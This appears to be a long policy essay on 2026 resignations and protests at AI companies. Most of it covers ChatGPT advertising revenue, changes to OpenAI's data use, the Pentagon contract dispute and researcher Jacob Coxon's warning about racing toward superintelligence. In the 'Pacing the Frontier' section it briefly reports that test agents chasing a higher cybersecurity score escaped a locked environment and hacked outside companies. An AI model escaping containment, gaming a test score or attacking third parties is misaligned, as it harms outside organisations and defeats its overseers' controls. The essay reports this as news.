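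Pedone compared Hitzig's essay to Greg Smith's *Why I Am Leaving Goldman Sachs*, a 2012 newspaper column that led to a television appearance and a bestselling book for Smith. Pedone did not mention any effect on Goldman's business.

xAI soon provided a partial test of Zabelin's point about technical staff. By mid-March, nine of the eleven people who had founded the company with Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, and these losses had stalled its biggest AI project, according to Fortune (2026). Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. So departures can clearly damage an AI company's product. Their effect on its value is harder to measure, because xAI had become part of SpaceX, a much larger business whose value depended on many other things.

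If Zabelin was right, the employees with the most leverage are the ones whose absence makes the models worse. At xAI, those people left without publicly asking for policy changes. Hitzig did propose changes, but her departure probably didn't make ChatGPT noticeably worse. Sharma's work on safeguards was important, but a company can often release a model on schedule with weaker safeguards, at least until something goes wrong.

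A researcher who is essential to the next model and refuses to work on it until the company changes a policy would have much more influence. None of the people who left in February had publicly made such a threat.

### Does rebellion achieve anything while companies want profit?

The Indian news outlet ABP Live took up this question in its column *Digital Disconnect*, which Doonited News had republished by 13 February. The columnist thought that dissent inside the companies "carries symbolic weight" because it showed that their own researchers were already debating the ethical problems of AI. The columnist also noted that the departing researchers were worried about where their companies were heading, and that none had accused their company of immediate wrongdoing.

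Among the people who left under their own names, Hitzig expected OpenAI to follow its rules at first, Sharma identified no misconduct, and Wu and Ba made no complaint. The anonymous former xAI employees, however, described serious failures that had already occurred. This matters because a regulator or court can more easily investigate something a company has done than something it might do. A warning can still help justify a new law, but passing one usually takes longer.

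The columnist ended more bleakly, claiming that an internal rebellion "will not really help solve anything until companies stop becoming greedy", and did not expect profiteering ever to stop. If that is right, resigning over ChatGPT's ads had little point.

But a company can change its mind about a product without wanting profit any less. A restaurant owner who cares only about money will stop selling a dish that keeps making customers ill, because the refunds and lawsuits cost more than the dish earns. Laws and boycotts depend on this, so they can work quite well against a greedy company, though they would be useless against one that didn't care about money. Hitzig's proposal for binding oversight relied on the same reasoning.

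The columnist had noticed part of this too, blaming the industry's behaviour earlier in the piece on the lack of strict policies and pointing out that OpenAI's promise not to maximise engagement was voluntary. A law could make that promise binding even if no one at OpenAI became less greedy.

In March, OpenAI indefinitely shelved the adult mode that Beiermeister had opposed. Altman had announced the feature in October 2025, and the company had already delayed it twice. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pushback from all three groups. OpenAI still needed money, since its forecasts of how much cash it would burn had grown.

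Launching adult mode had instead become riskier. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age checks also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so if that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have gained access. This would have created legal and political risks shortly before a share listing.

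It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to employees. Investors had raised concerns about the effects on society, which suggests that Zabelin's account of them was a little too sweeping. OpenAI also had difficulty training models to write erotic content it had previously taught them to avoid, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The company was cutting other products too, and announced the closure of its Sora video app in the same week. Beiermeister had objected months earlier, with no visible effect by the time OpenAI fired her. Staff opposition probably helped, but it succeeded only alongside investors' doubts and a serious technical problem.

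Adult mode was also much easier to give up than advertising because OpenAI had not launched it. Advertising had already begun, and OpenAI was counting on free users for an average of $22 billion a year. OpenAI could also measure how often its age checks failed, and anyone could understand what a 12% error rate meant, but nobody had a comparable figure for how often ads chosen from people's chats would manipulate them.

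So the columnist was wrong to suggest that nothing can improve while companies pursue profit. But the column was closer to the truth about the February resignations, because none of them had yet hurt OpenAI enough to make it reconsider advertising.

### Losing the referees

City AM, a London business newspaper, was more concerned that companies under growing pressure to earn money were losing the people they had hired to ask difficult questions. Its article *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* probably appeared in late February or early March 2026, since it described Hitzig as having quit "a couple of weeks ago". The article compared the departures to a canary in a coal mine, but acknowledged that ethics was not always the only reason people gave for leaving.

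City AM's article is an unreliable source for Hitzig's own words. It quoted her as writing that people confide things to chatbots that they might never have typed into a search bar, followed by a list that included work and money. As Gizmodo quoted her essay, the sentence listed "their medical fears, their relationship problems, their beliefs about God and the afterlife". City AM kept her general point but left out religion, one of her more striking examples.

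"Referee" is also a generous description of these jobs. A referee can stop play and send a player off. There is no public evidence that Hitzig or Sharma could block a product, and OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite Beiermeister's opposition. They were closer to advisers, whose employers were free to ignore them.

Losing an adviser can still weaken a check on the company. Someone who sees a product before its launch can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, and can raise it with people who would rather not hear about it. In the case of adult mode, the advisory board could only advise, but its opposition gave investors and executives another reason to hesitate. An error rate also cannot influence a decision unless someone measures it and reports it honestly. If the people willing to do that leave and nobody replaces them, a company may launch a harmful product because its executives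 don't know how harmful it is.

A reasonable counterargument is that critics inside an AI company, like the in-house doubters Hirschman described, may be easy to ignore and can make the company look more careful than it is. A critic who leaves and explains why may tell the public more than one who stays, though how much the public learns depends on what the critic can disclose. Hitzig explained her reasoning in detail, but Sharma's two documents remained inside Anthropic.

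City AM's argument therefore works best for people who had real influence inside a company and say little after leaving, because the company loses a critic and the public learns almost nothing. It applies less well to Hitzig, who had little visible power over the decision to sell ads and whose essay brought her objections far more attention than they would have received inside OpenAI.

The number of resignations is also a poor measure of how well a company checks itself. OpenAI may have weakened its internal checks more by dissolving the mission alignment team, from which nobody resigned, than by losing Hitzig. A company can replace someone who leaves, although the replacement may be less inclined to object after seeing what happened to the last person. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know whether anyone still did the work, whether that person saw products before launch, and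 how often executives changed a plan as a result. AI companies seldom publish that information.

City AM also considered whether Britain could act as a check on the companies. The British government has an institute that studies AI safety, but it is also trying to attract investment from the industry. An official responsible for both may hesitate to confront a company that is about to build a data centre. However, a government can give its inspectors legal powers that no AI company is likely to give its own researchers, and those powers remain when an inspector resigns.

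## What happened to ChatGPT advertising from February to December 2026

There is no sign that the February resignations slowed ChatGPT's advertising. By 26 March, about six weeks after OpenAI began testing ads, it had more than 600 advertisers and annualised ad sales of $100 million, according to PPC Land (2026). By early December, annualised sales had reached $3 billion and the ads had spread from the United States to at least 89 countries.

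| Date in 2026 | Annualised run rate | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | $100 million | More than 600 advertisers, United States only |
| 31 August | $1 billion | Tens of thousands of advertisers, more than 40 countries |
| 21 October | No new figure | More than 100,000 advertisers since launch, 89 countries |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | No new figure |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | No new figure |

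The August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October ones from its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the last two run rates at an industry event. Advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion pace may not last.

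OpenAI's count of 100,000 advertisers covered every advertiser that had run a campaign since February, including any that had since stopped. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* instead described them as current users of the platform, up from 20,000 in late August.

OpenAI grew the business largely by making ads cheaper and easier to buy. PPC Land reported that within nine weeks the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to as little as $25, and the company cut the minimum commitment from $200,000 to $50,000. In late April it began showing ads to people who weren't logged in. In May it opened its self-service ads manager to US advertisers of all sizes, according to Digiday's "Expand thoughtfully".

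In March, with 600 advertisers, OpenAI's annualised ad revenue was about $167,000 per advertiser. By the end of August, when The Information counted 20,000 advertisers, it was about $50,000. A few large accounts may still have provided much of the money, but OpenAI probably depended less on any one brand. An advertiser boycott would have been easier to organise in March.

### How much the ads earned

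OpenAI told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The total is about $190 billion, whereas before the launch OpenAI had projected $110 billion from nonpaying users through 2030. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because Go subscribers pay and also see ads, but OpenAI clearly didn't expect less from advertising after Hitzig left.

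The company has not published its advertising revenue for 2026, but the run rates allow a rough estimate. This assumes that the rate rose in a straight line from zero on 9 February to $0.1 billion on 26 March, then to $1 billion on 31 August and $2 billion just before Cyber Monday, and then jumped to $3 billion and stayed there until the end of the year. Multiplying each period's average rate by its share of the year and adding the results gives the revenue.

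| Period | Average run rate | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | $0.05 billion | 45 | $0.01 billion |
| 26 March to 31 August | $0.55 billion | 158 | $0.24 billion |
| 31 August to 30 November | $1.5 billion | 91 | $0.37 billion |
| December | $3 billion | 31 | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | **325** | **$0.87 billion** |

This estimate of roughly $0.9 billion is probably a little high. If the rate fell back to $2 billion after Cyber Monday, the total would be about $0.8 billion. The estimate also assumes straight-line growth, which overstates revenue early in a period if growth was speeding up, as it seems to have been. Ad revenue rose by more than 25% in the first weeks of August, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, faster than the straight line allows.

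On this estimate, OpenAI earned about a third of the $2.5 billion it had forecast for the year. In August, eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* made the target look closer than it was, because the figure in its headline was an annual pace rather than revenue for the year. To earn $2.5 billion by 31 December, OpenAI would have needed an average run rate of nearly $7 billion over the last four months. It could still accurately tell investors that it ended the year selling ads at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

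The 2030 forecast is much more demanding. It assumes 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products each week, which would make advertising worth about $36 a year per user. In December, a $3 billion run rate spread over 1.2 billion weekly users came to $2.50 each. OpenAI would therefore have to more than double its audience and earn about 15 times as much from each person. It could earn more per person by showing more ads or charging more for them, and advertisers usually pay more when a platform knows who is likely to buy, which creates the pressure Hitzig was worried about.

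Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, treated the August milestone with some amusement. Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, thought OpenAI was hoping to repeat that history but didn't think it was doing so.

### The losses grew faster

The estimated $0.87 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 would cover about 6% of the $14 billion loss that OpenAI had once projected for the year. By November that projection was badly out of date. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. That $0.8 billion increase was almost as large as the estimated advertising revenue for the whole year.

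Those losses exclude share-based pay, as the $14 billion projection did. Share-based pay came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, because quarterly revenue grew by nearly half to $10 billion.

That growth then stalled. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly where it had been two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. (Reports in September had put it at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained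 that the higher figure counted sales through cloud partners the way Anthropic does.)

OpenAI now expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it had forecast early in the year. The estimated ad revenue would cover about 2% of that, before the costs of running the ad business. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Fortune, and planned to list its shares in 2027.

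*OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) reports that internal projections put OpenAI's cumulative negative cash flow at about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. If those projections already include the $190 billion from advertising, giving up the ads would leave investors a far larger shortfall to cover.

OpenAI had more reason to keep its ads in December than in February. They brought in perhaps 2.5% of the $35 billion in total revenue it projected for 2026, but ad revenue was growing quickly while overall sales had flattened. When Fortune asked about the slowdown, a spokesperson said advertising was "scaling rapidly." In early December, the company wanted staff to focus on short-term revenue rather than on adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

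That instruction is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that it runs ads to give more people access. The ads probably didn't pay for free access in 2026. PitchBook had estimated the cost of running models for free users at about $2.9 billion, so $0.87 billion would cover less than a third. The number of users had also grown since that estimate.

### How many customers would have to leave?

A loss of subscribers could have cancelled out the advertising income. A Plus subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so OpenAI would lose $0.87 billion if about 3.6 million subscribers left for a full year, and $2.5 billion if about 10.4 million did. Those departures would be roughly 10% and 30% of the 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers that ChatGPT reportedly had in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The true break-even numbers are higher because this calculation ignores the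 computing costs that OpenAI would save.

A boycott on that scale was unlikely, partly because Plus subscribers don't see the ads. Those who cancelled in protest but kept using ChatGPT would start seeing them, and people who dislike ads have a reason to subscribe to Plus. Go subscribers do see ads, but at $8 a month, about 9 million of them would have to cancel for a year to offset the $0.87 billion.

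Free users have the most reason to complain about ads but the least leverage over OpenAI. At December's rate, advertising brought in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, so losing one Plus subscriber would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing nearly 100 free users. This comparison slightly undervalues free users, because the $2.50 is an average over all 1.2 billion weekly users, including subscribers and others who never see ads, and because it leaves out the chance that free users will later subscribe. Even so, OpenAI could lose many free users without a noticeable effect on its revenue.

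The available evidence suggests that ChatGPT gained more users than it lost. Its weekly users rose from nearly 900 million in January to more than 1.2 billion in October, and 金融界 reported in November that the number of paying users was still rising. Landymore wrote that many users were furious about the ads but did not say how many left.

OpenAI said in March that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people were dismissing the ads. It didn't publish the numbers or define the metrics. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of approval, since most people ignore ads they dislike. ChatGPT's continued growth is consistent with the Forrester survey, in which 83% expected to keep using the free version with ads. But overall growth can hide the loss of existing users when new users are joining in new markets.

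OpenAI had predicted that Plus subscriptions would fall by 80% during 2026 as people moved to Go, so even a sharp fall would not have been good evidence of a protest.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The table compares OpenAI's main promises from January and February with its practice by December.

| Promise | Later practice | Broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ads, separate from answers | OpenAI said it kept both rules, but tested sponsored agents and planned more "native" formats | No known breach |
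| Answers that ads do not influence | OpenAI repeated the promise | No known breach, but outsiders can barely check |
| Conversations private from advertisers, and no sale of users' data | OpenAI started collecting purchase data and sharing some users' identifiers with marketing partners | No known breach, but much wider data use |
| Control over personalisation, and a way to avoid ads | The controls and ad-free plans remained, but people had to opt out of marketing data sharing | No |
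| No ads for under-18s or near sensitive topics during the test | OpenAI extended ads to people who weren't logged in | No known breach, but harder to enforce |
| No optimising for time spent | OpenAI's internal targets are not public | Unknown |

A new US privacy policy dated 30 April made the biggest changes to data use. It allowed OpenAI to receive information from advertisers and data partners, including purchase records, to measure and improve its ads. It also let OpenAI share limited information with "select marketing partners" to promote its own products on other companies' sites.

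Buying an ad in ChatGPT does not in itself give a company the user's data, but OpenAI can pass an identifier to an outside partner so that the same person sees an ad for ChatGPT elsewhere. Some of the coverage confused these two flows of data. eMarketer's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the policy a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, while acknowledging that the policy didn't authorise any sales. PPC Land said more precisely that the January commitments remained intact "in letter".

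eMarketer reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Adweek the company does not share users' conversations with marketers. But the company may share "limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs or device IDs" for people who do not opt out. Marketing cookies were therefore on by default, including for free users who had never opened the setting. This fits CIPPIC's cynical reading of OpenAI's promise of control.

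By August OpenAI had also added standard online advertising tools, including the pixel, a piece of code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare running shoes, clicks on an ad and buys a pair. The shop's pixel can report the sale to OpenAI, and OpenAI can use that information to work out which ads lead to purchases. The shop never sees the conversation, so OpenAI has kept its promise, but OpenAI now knows both what the person said and what they bought.

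If the shop's ad appears only in conversations about a certain subject, the shop can also guess that anyone who clicks was discussing that subject, even if the conversation itself is kept private.

OpenAI also added custom audiences. On most platforms, this tool lets an advertiser supply a list of people, such as past customers, for the platform to find among its users. Its addition comes closest to a retreat from what OpenAI said in February, when it wrote that its protections would include "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". OpenAI didn't define "narrow", and a minimum audience size might be enough to satisfy it, so custom audiences don't clearly break the promise. But they do allow more precise targeting than matching an ad to the topic of a chat.

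OpenAI had used past chats to personalise ads from the start, so its new wording in August may suggest a bigger change than there was. It said that, depending on the country and the user's settings, it might draw on the person's "broader ChatGPT experience". That phrase could cover more than chats and memories, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had begun to use anything else.

OpenAI also described its privacy promise more narrowly in August. The February post had ruled out giving advertisers users' conversations, memories or personal details, but the August announcement mentioned only "people’s private conversations". OpenAI may have left out the rest because the announcement was short and aimed at advertisers, so the omission does not show that it withdrew those promises.

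Extending ads to people who weren't logged in made it harder for OpenAI to exclude under-18s, because it has less information for predicting someone's age when they have no account or chat history. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI knowingly showed ads to children.

OpenAI held back on some advertising for longer than its critics might have expected. It had left itself free to put ads on more of its paid plans but had not done so by late October. The Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans still had no ads, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026).

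### Hitzig's predictions

Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles, and as far as anyone outside the company can tell, it did. This was the least risky of her predictions, since a company has an obvious reason to behave well while journalists are watching a launch.

Hitzig's most important prediction was that OpenAI would later override its own rules. By December there was no clear example of this. PPC Land called the April privacy policy "precisely the kind of structural step" that she had described, and it did move in the direction she had warned about. But OpenAI had mostly expanded in ways its rules already allowed. She had thought the company might promise too much and fail to keep to it, but it may have rarely needed to break its promises because it had made so few about its own use of data.

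The timing also doesn't quite fit her account, in which the rules would weaken as OpenAI came to depend on advertising money. OpenAI published the new privacy policy when its last reported advertising run rate was $100 million, far too little for a company of its size to depend on. It seems to have been responding to the revenue it hoped for and to what advertisers needed before they would spend more. In the spring, OpenAI could tell advertisers only how many people had seen or clicked on an ad, but they were used to knowing how many had bought something.

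In August, days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were still complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI's announcement described a retailer that had earned back three times what it spent. A single example chosen by OpenAI doesn't refute the agencies' complaint, but it suggests that OpenAI thought it had to prove its ads worked. Advertisers could withhold money until they got better measurement, and within months they got it. Hitzig had no comparable way to make OpenAI restrict its use of data.

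Her description of the "economic engine" has held up best. OpenAI's losses rose, it raised its expectations for advertising, and it prepared to sell shares based on those expectations. Each of these makes it more expensive to refuse a profitable change to the ads. But advertising was perhaps only 2.5% of revenue in 2026, so keeping the original rules didn't yet mean giving up much money. OpenAI's record so far is therefore only weak evidence that it would keep them in 2028 or 2030.

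Hitzig's comparison with Facebook looks somewhat better than it did in February. Facebook's advertisers also use pixels and custom audiences, which let them target people based on who they are and what they have bought. ChatGPT's ads combined Facebook's approach with the more Google-like one that Fidji Simo had described. Google's own advertising has combined the two for years.

Nobody has shown whether the ads manipulated people by using what they had confided, which was the harm Hitzig feared most. OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust and relevance "have remained strong", again without publishing them. Outside researchers would need the company's data to find out whether anxious or lonely people were more likely to see a particular ad or to buy from it.

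The next test is likely to be the formats that OpenAI called "more native". In advertising, a native format looks like the material around it. So far, people have had to click on an ad to reach a sponsored agent. If such an agent appeared inside an ordinary answer, only the label would separate advice from advertising, and Hitzig's prediction about broken rules would be much closer to coming true.

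### Her alternatives, and the law

By early December, OpenAI had announced none of Hitzig's three alternatives. It moved closest to the subsidy, in that business customers had come to provide more than half of its revenue, but their money supplemented advertising revenue instead of replacing it. The company as a whole also had no profits with which to subsidise anyone, since it was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in.

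OpenAI did not put its use of personal data under binding outside control. In its announcements it continued to cite its own principles and its own unpublished measurements, which is roughly what Hitzig meant by "a blog post of principles". It also did not hand the archive of users' conversations to a trust or cooperative, which would probably have had to approve the use of purchase data, the custom audiences and the wider personalisation, and might have refused some of them.

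No new law or regulator's order specifically about chatbot advertising appears to have taken effect in this period, but existing privacy laws had some influence. Laws in several US states let people opt out of having their data shared for targeted advertising, and PPC Land attributed the April disclosures and opt-outs partly to those laws. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and it said in August that its use of wider personal context depended on the country.

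These rules bind OpenAI even when they hurt its revenue, as Hitzig wanted an overseer's decisions to do. But they mostly require the company to tell people what it is doing and let them refuse. If a user leaves the settings alone, the rules don't forbid OpenAI to choose ads based on an intimate conversation. PPC Land also questioned whether receiving purchase records might require OpenAI to register as a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, in California and some other states. Registration would bring some paperwork and more scrutiny, but OpenAI could keep using the records.

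## Staff petitions and Jacob Coxon's resignation, March to October 2026

OpenAI's staff do not appear to have organised any public petition against the ads. But within weeks of Hitzig's resignation, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a joint letter about the military use of AI.

### The Pentagon dispute

In talks over a revised contract with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously given only to foreign companies. Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI secured its own Pentagon deal, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees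 back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

The joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together to continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on those two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the total later reached nearly 900. Employees of rival companies had reason to act together, because a company that refuses military work alone may lose it to a competitor, as Anthropic just had.

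More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Other tech workers also wanted Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

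At least one person left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on robotics there since November 2024, announced in early March that she had resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Several outlets called her the head of robotics, but OpenAI said she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

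Kalinowski called her complaint "a governance concern first and foremost", because OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining its safeguards. She did not object to defence work in itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal* reported that Altman promised adjustments to the contract. But he was also facing the open letter and public attacks from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it is hard to credit Kalinowski's resignation with the change.

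Google's staff had less success with their April letter against classified military work, and the company signed its deal anyway. They argued that such work could lead to lethal weapons or mass surveillance without their knowledge. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

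### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

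A week later, employees of several competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors, could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

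The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that they came from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

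Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral body able to check that every company was complying (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were not asking any company to slow down immediately.

In a hypothetical example, a three-month pause might cost a lab $1 billion if its rivals paused too, but $10 billion if they carried on and took its customers. If unhappy staff could cost the lab $3 billion by leaving, its managers still wouldn't pause alone, but they would have good reason to accept a pause that bound everyone. The signatories were asking for tools that could make such a joint pause possible. Those tools could reduce what a lab loses by slowing down, but only once they exist and governments or companies agree to use them.

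Signatories also gave up much less than people who resigned. They kept their salaries, their shares and their access to the next model, and at Anthropic they were agreeing with their own chief executive. thezvi noted that OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. Some people evidently still saw a risk, because the copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the original signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

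Because people risked so little by signing, managers learned little about who would leave if nothing changed. The signatories in OpenAI's 2023 revolt, by contrast, had threatened to leave. Researchers did at least learn from the July statement that many colleagues and competitors shared their concerns, which probably made it easier to speak up later.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He had spent his career making models more capable, whereas most of those who had resigned in protest before him worked on safety or policy.

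Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US time. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, copied the posts into a newsletter the same evening, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also dated them to late Tuesday. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gave Monday. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* gave Wednesday, but City AM is based in London, where it was already Wednesday.

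Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

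Coxon's accusation is harder for Anthropic to answer by pointing to its safety research. He thought that research was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he had not called it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* observed. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

He also appealed to researchers at the labs. He wrote that they could put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He didn't specify those conditions or set a date by which people should refuse to work.

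Coxon told New York Magazine that a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about plans for the next year had persuaded him to leave, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). He had expected all of society to be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close, but he found that some of those involved no longer counted on regulation arriving in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He was also becoming frightened of the models he would soon help to train.

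Coxon told Axios in another interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Both he and Hitzig predicted how competition or revenue would affect a company's conduct, and neither disclosed a hidden breach.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). On 9 September, Axios reported that the main post had over 115 million views, and the next day Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million. The number of people reached may have been considerably lower than the number of views, because one person can see a post several times.

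Some critics suspected that such warnings were marketing, since a company sounds valuable if its product might end the world. Coxon had a good reply, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees had to stay six before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so the reporter Amrith Ramkumar overstated the point in an interview with TPT by saying that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". But accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

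### Agreement from inside Anthropic

Coxon's exit differed from those in February mainly in how people who still worked for the company responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, wrote, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

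Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, also backed Coxon, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies were continuing partly because of commercial incentives and partly out of fear of less careful rivals.

Hubinger and Marks expressed fears similar to those Hieu Pham of OpenAI had voiced in February, but they did so in support of a colleague who had just resigned. Because they knew Anthropic's safety work from the inside, their support made it hard for the company to dismiss Coxon's warning as the misunderstanding of someone who had been there for only four months.

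Hubinger, however, thought Anthropic was "trying its best", while Coxon accused it of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger also thought the risk from existing models was low, City AM reported. Neither he nor Marks publicly threatened to leave or demanded a specific change. Their posts confirmed the danger, but gave Anthropic's managers little reason to expect that either man would leave if the company refused to slow down.

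Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", though he was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

### Hitzig and Coxon compared

| | Hitzig, February | Coxon, September |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Another way to fund free access, or binding outside control over the use of personal data | An end to the race, with no specific policy; colleagues should call for "different conditions" |
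| Could the employer grant it alone? | Largely | Only by risking its position against rivals |
| Cost of granting it | Part of OpenAI's future advertising revenue | Slower development of Anthropic's main product |
| Immediate loss to the employer | One economist | One pretraining researcher, and damaging publicity before a share listing |
| Public support from serving colleagues | None known | At least two leaders of safety teams |

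Hitzig asked for much less than Coxon, whose demand was probably several times more expensive. OpenAI had told investors to expect about $190 billion from advertising through 2030. If binding limits on data use had cut that by a fifth, the company would have given up $38 billion over five years. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If slowing down alone had reduced that by a tenth, its owners would have lost $200 billion. These percentages are invented, and revenue is not the same as company value, so the comparison is rough.

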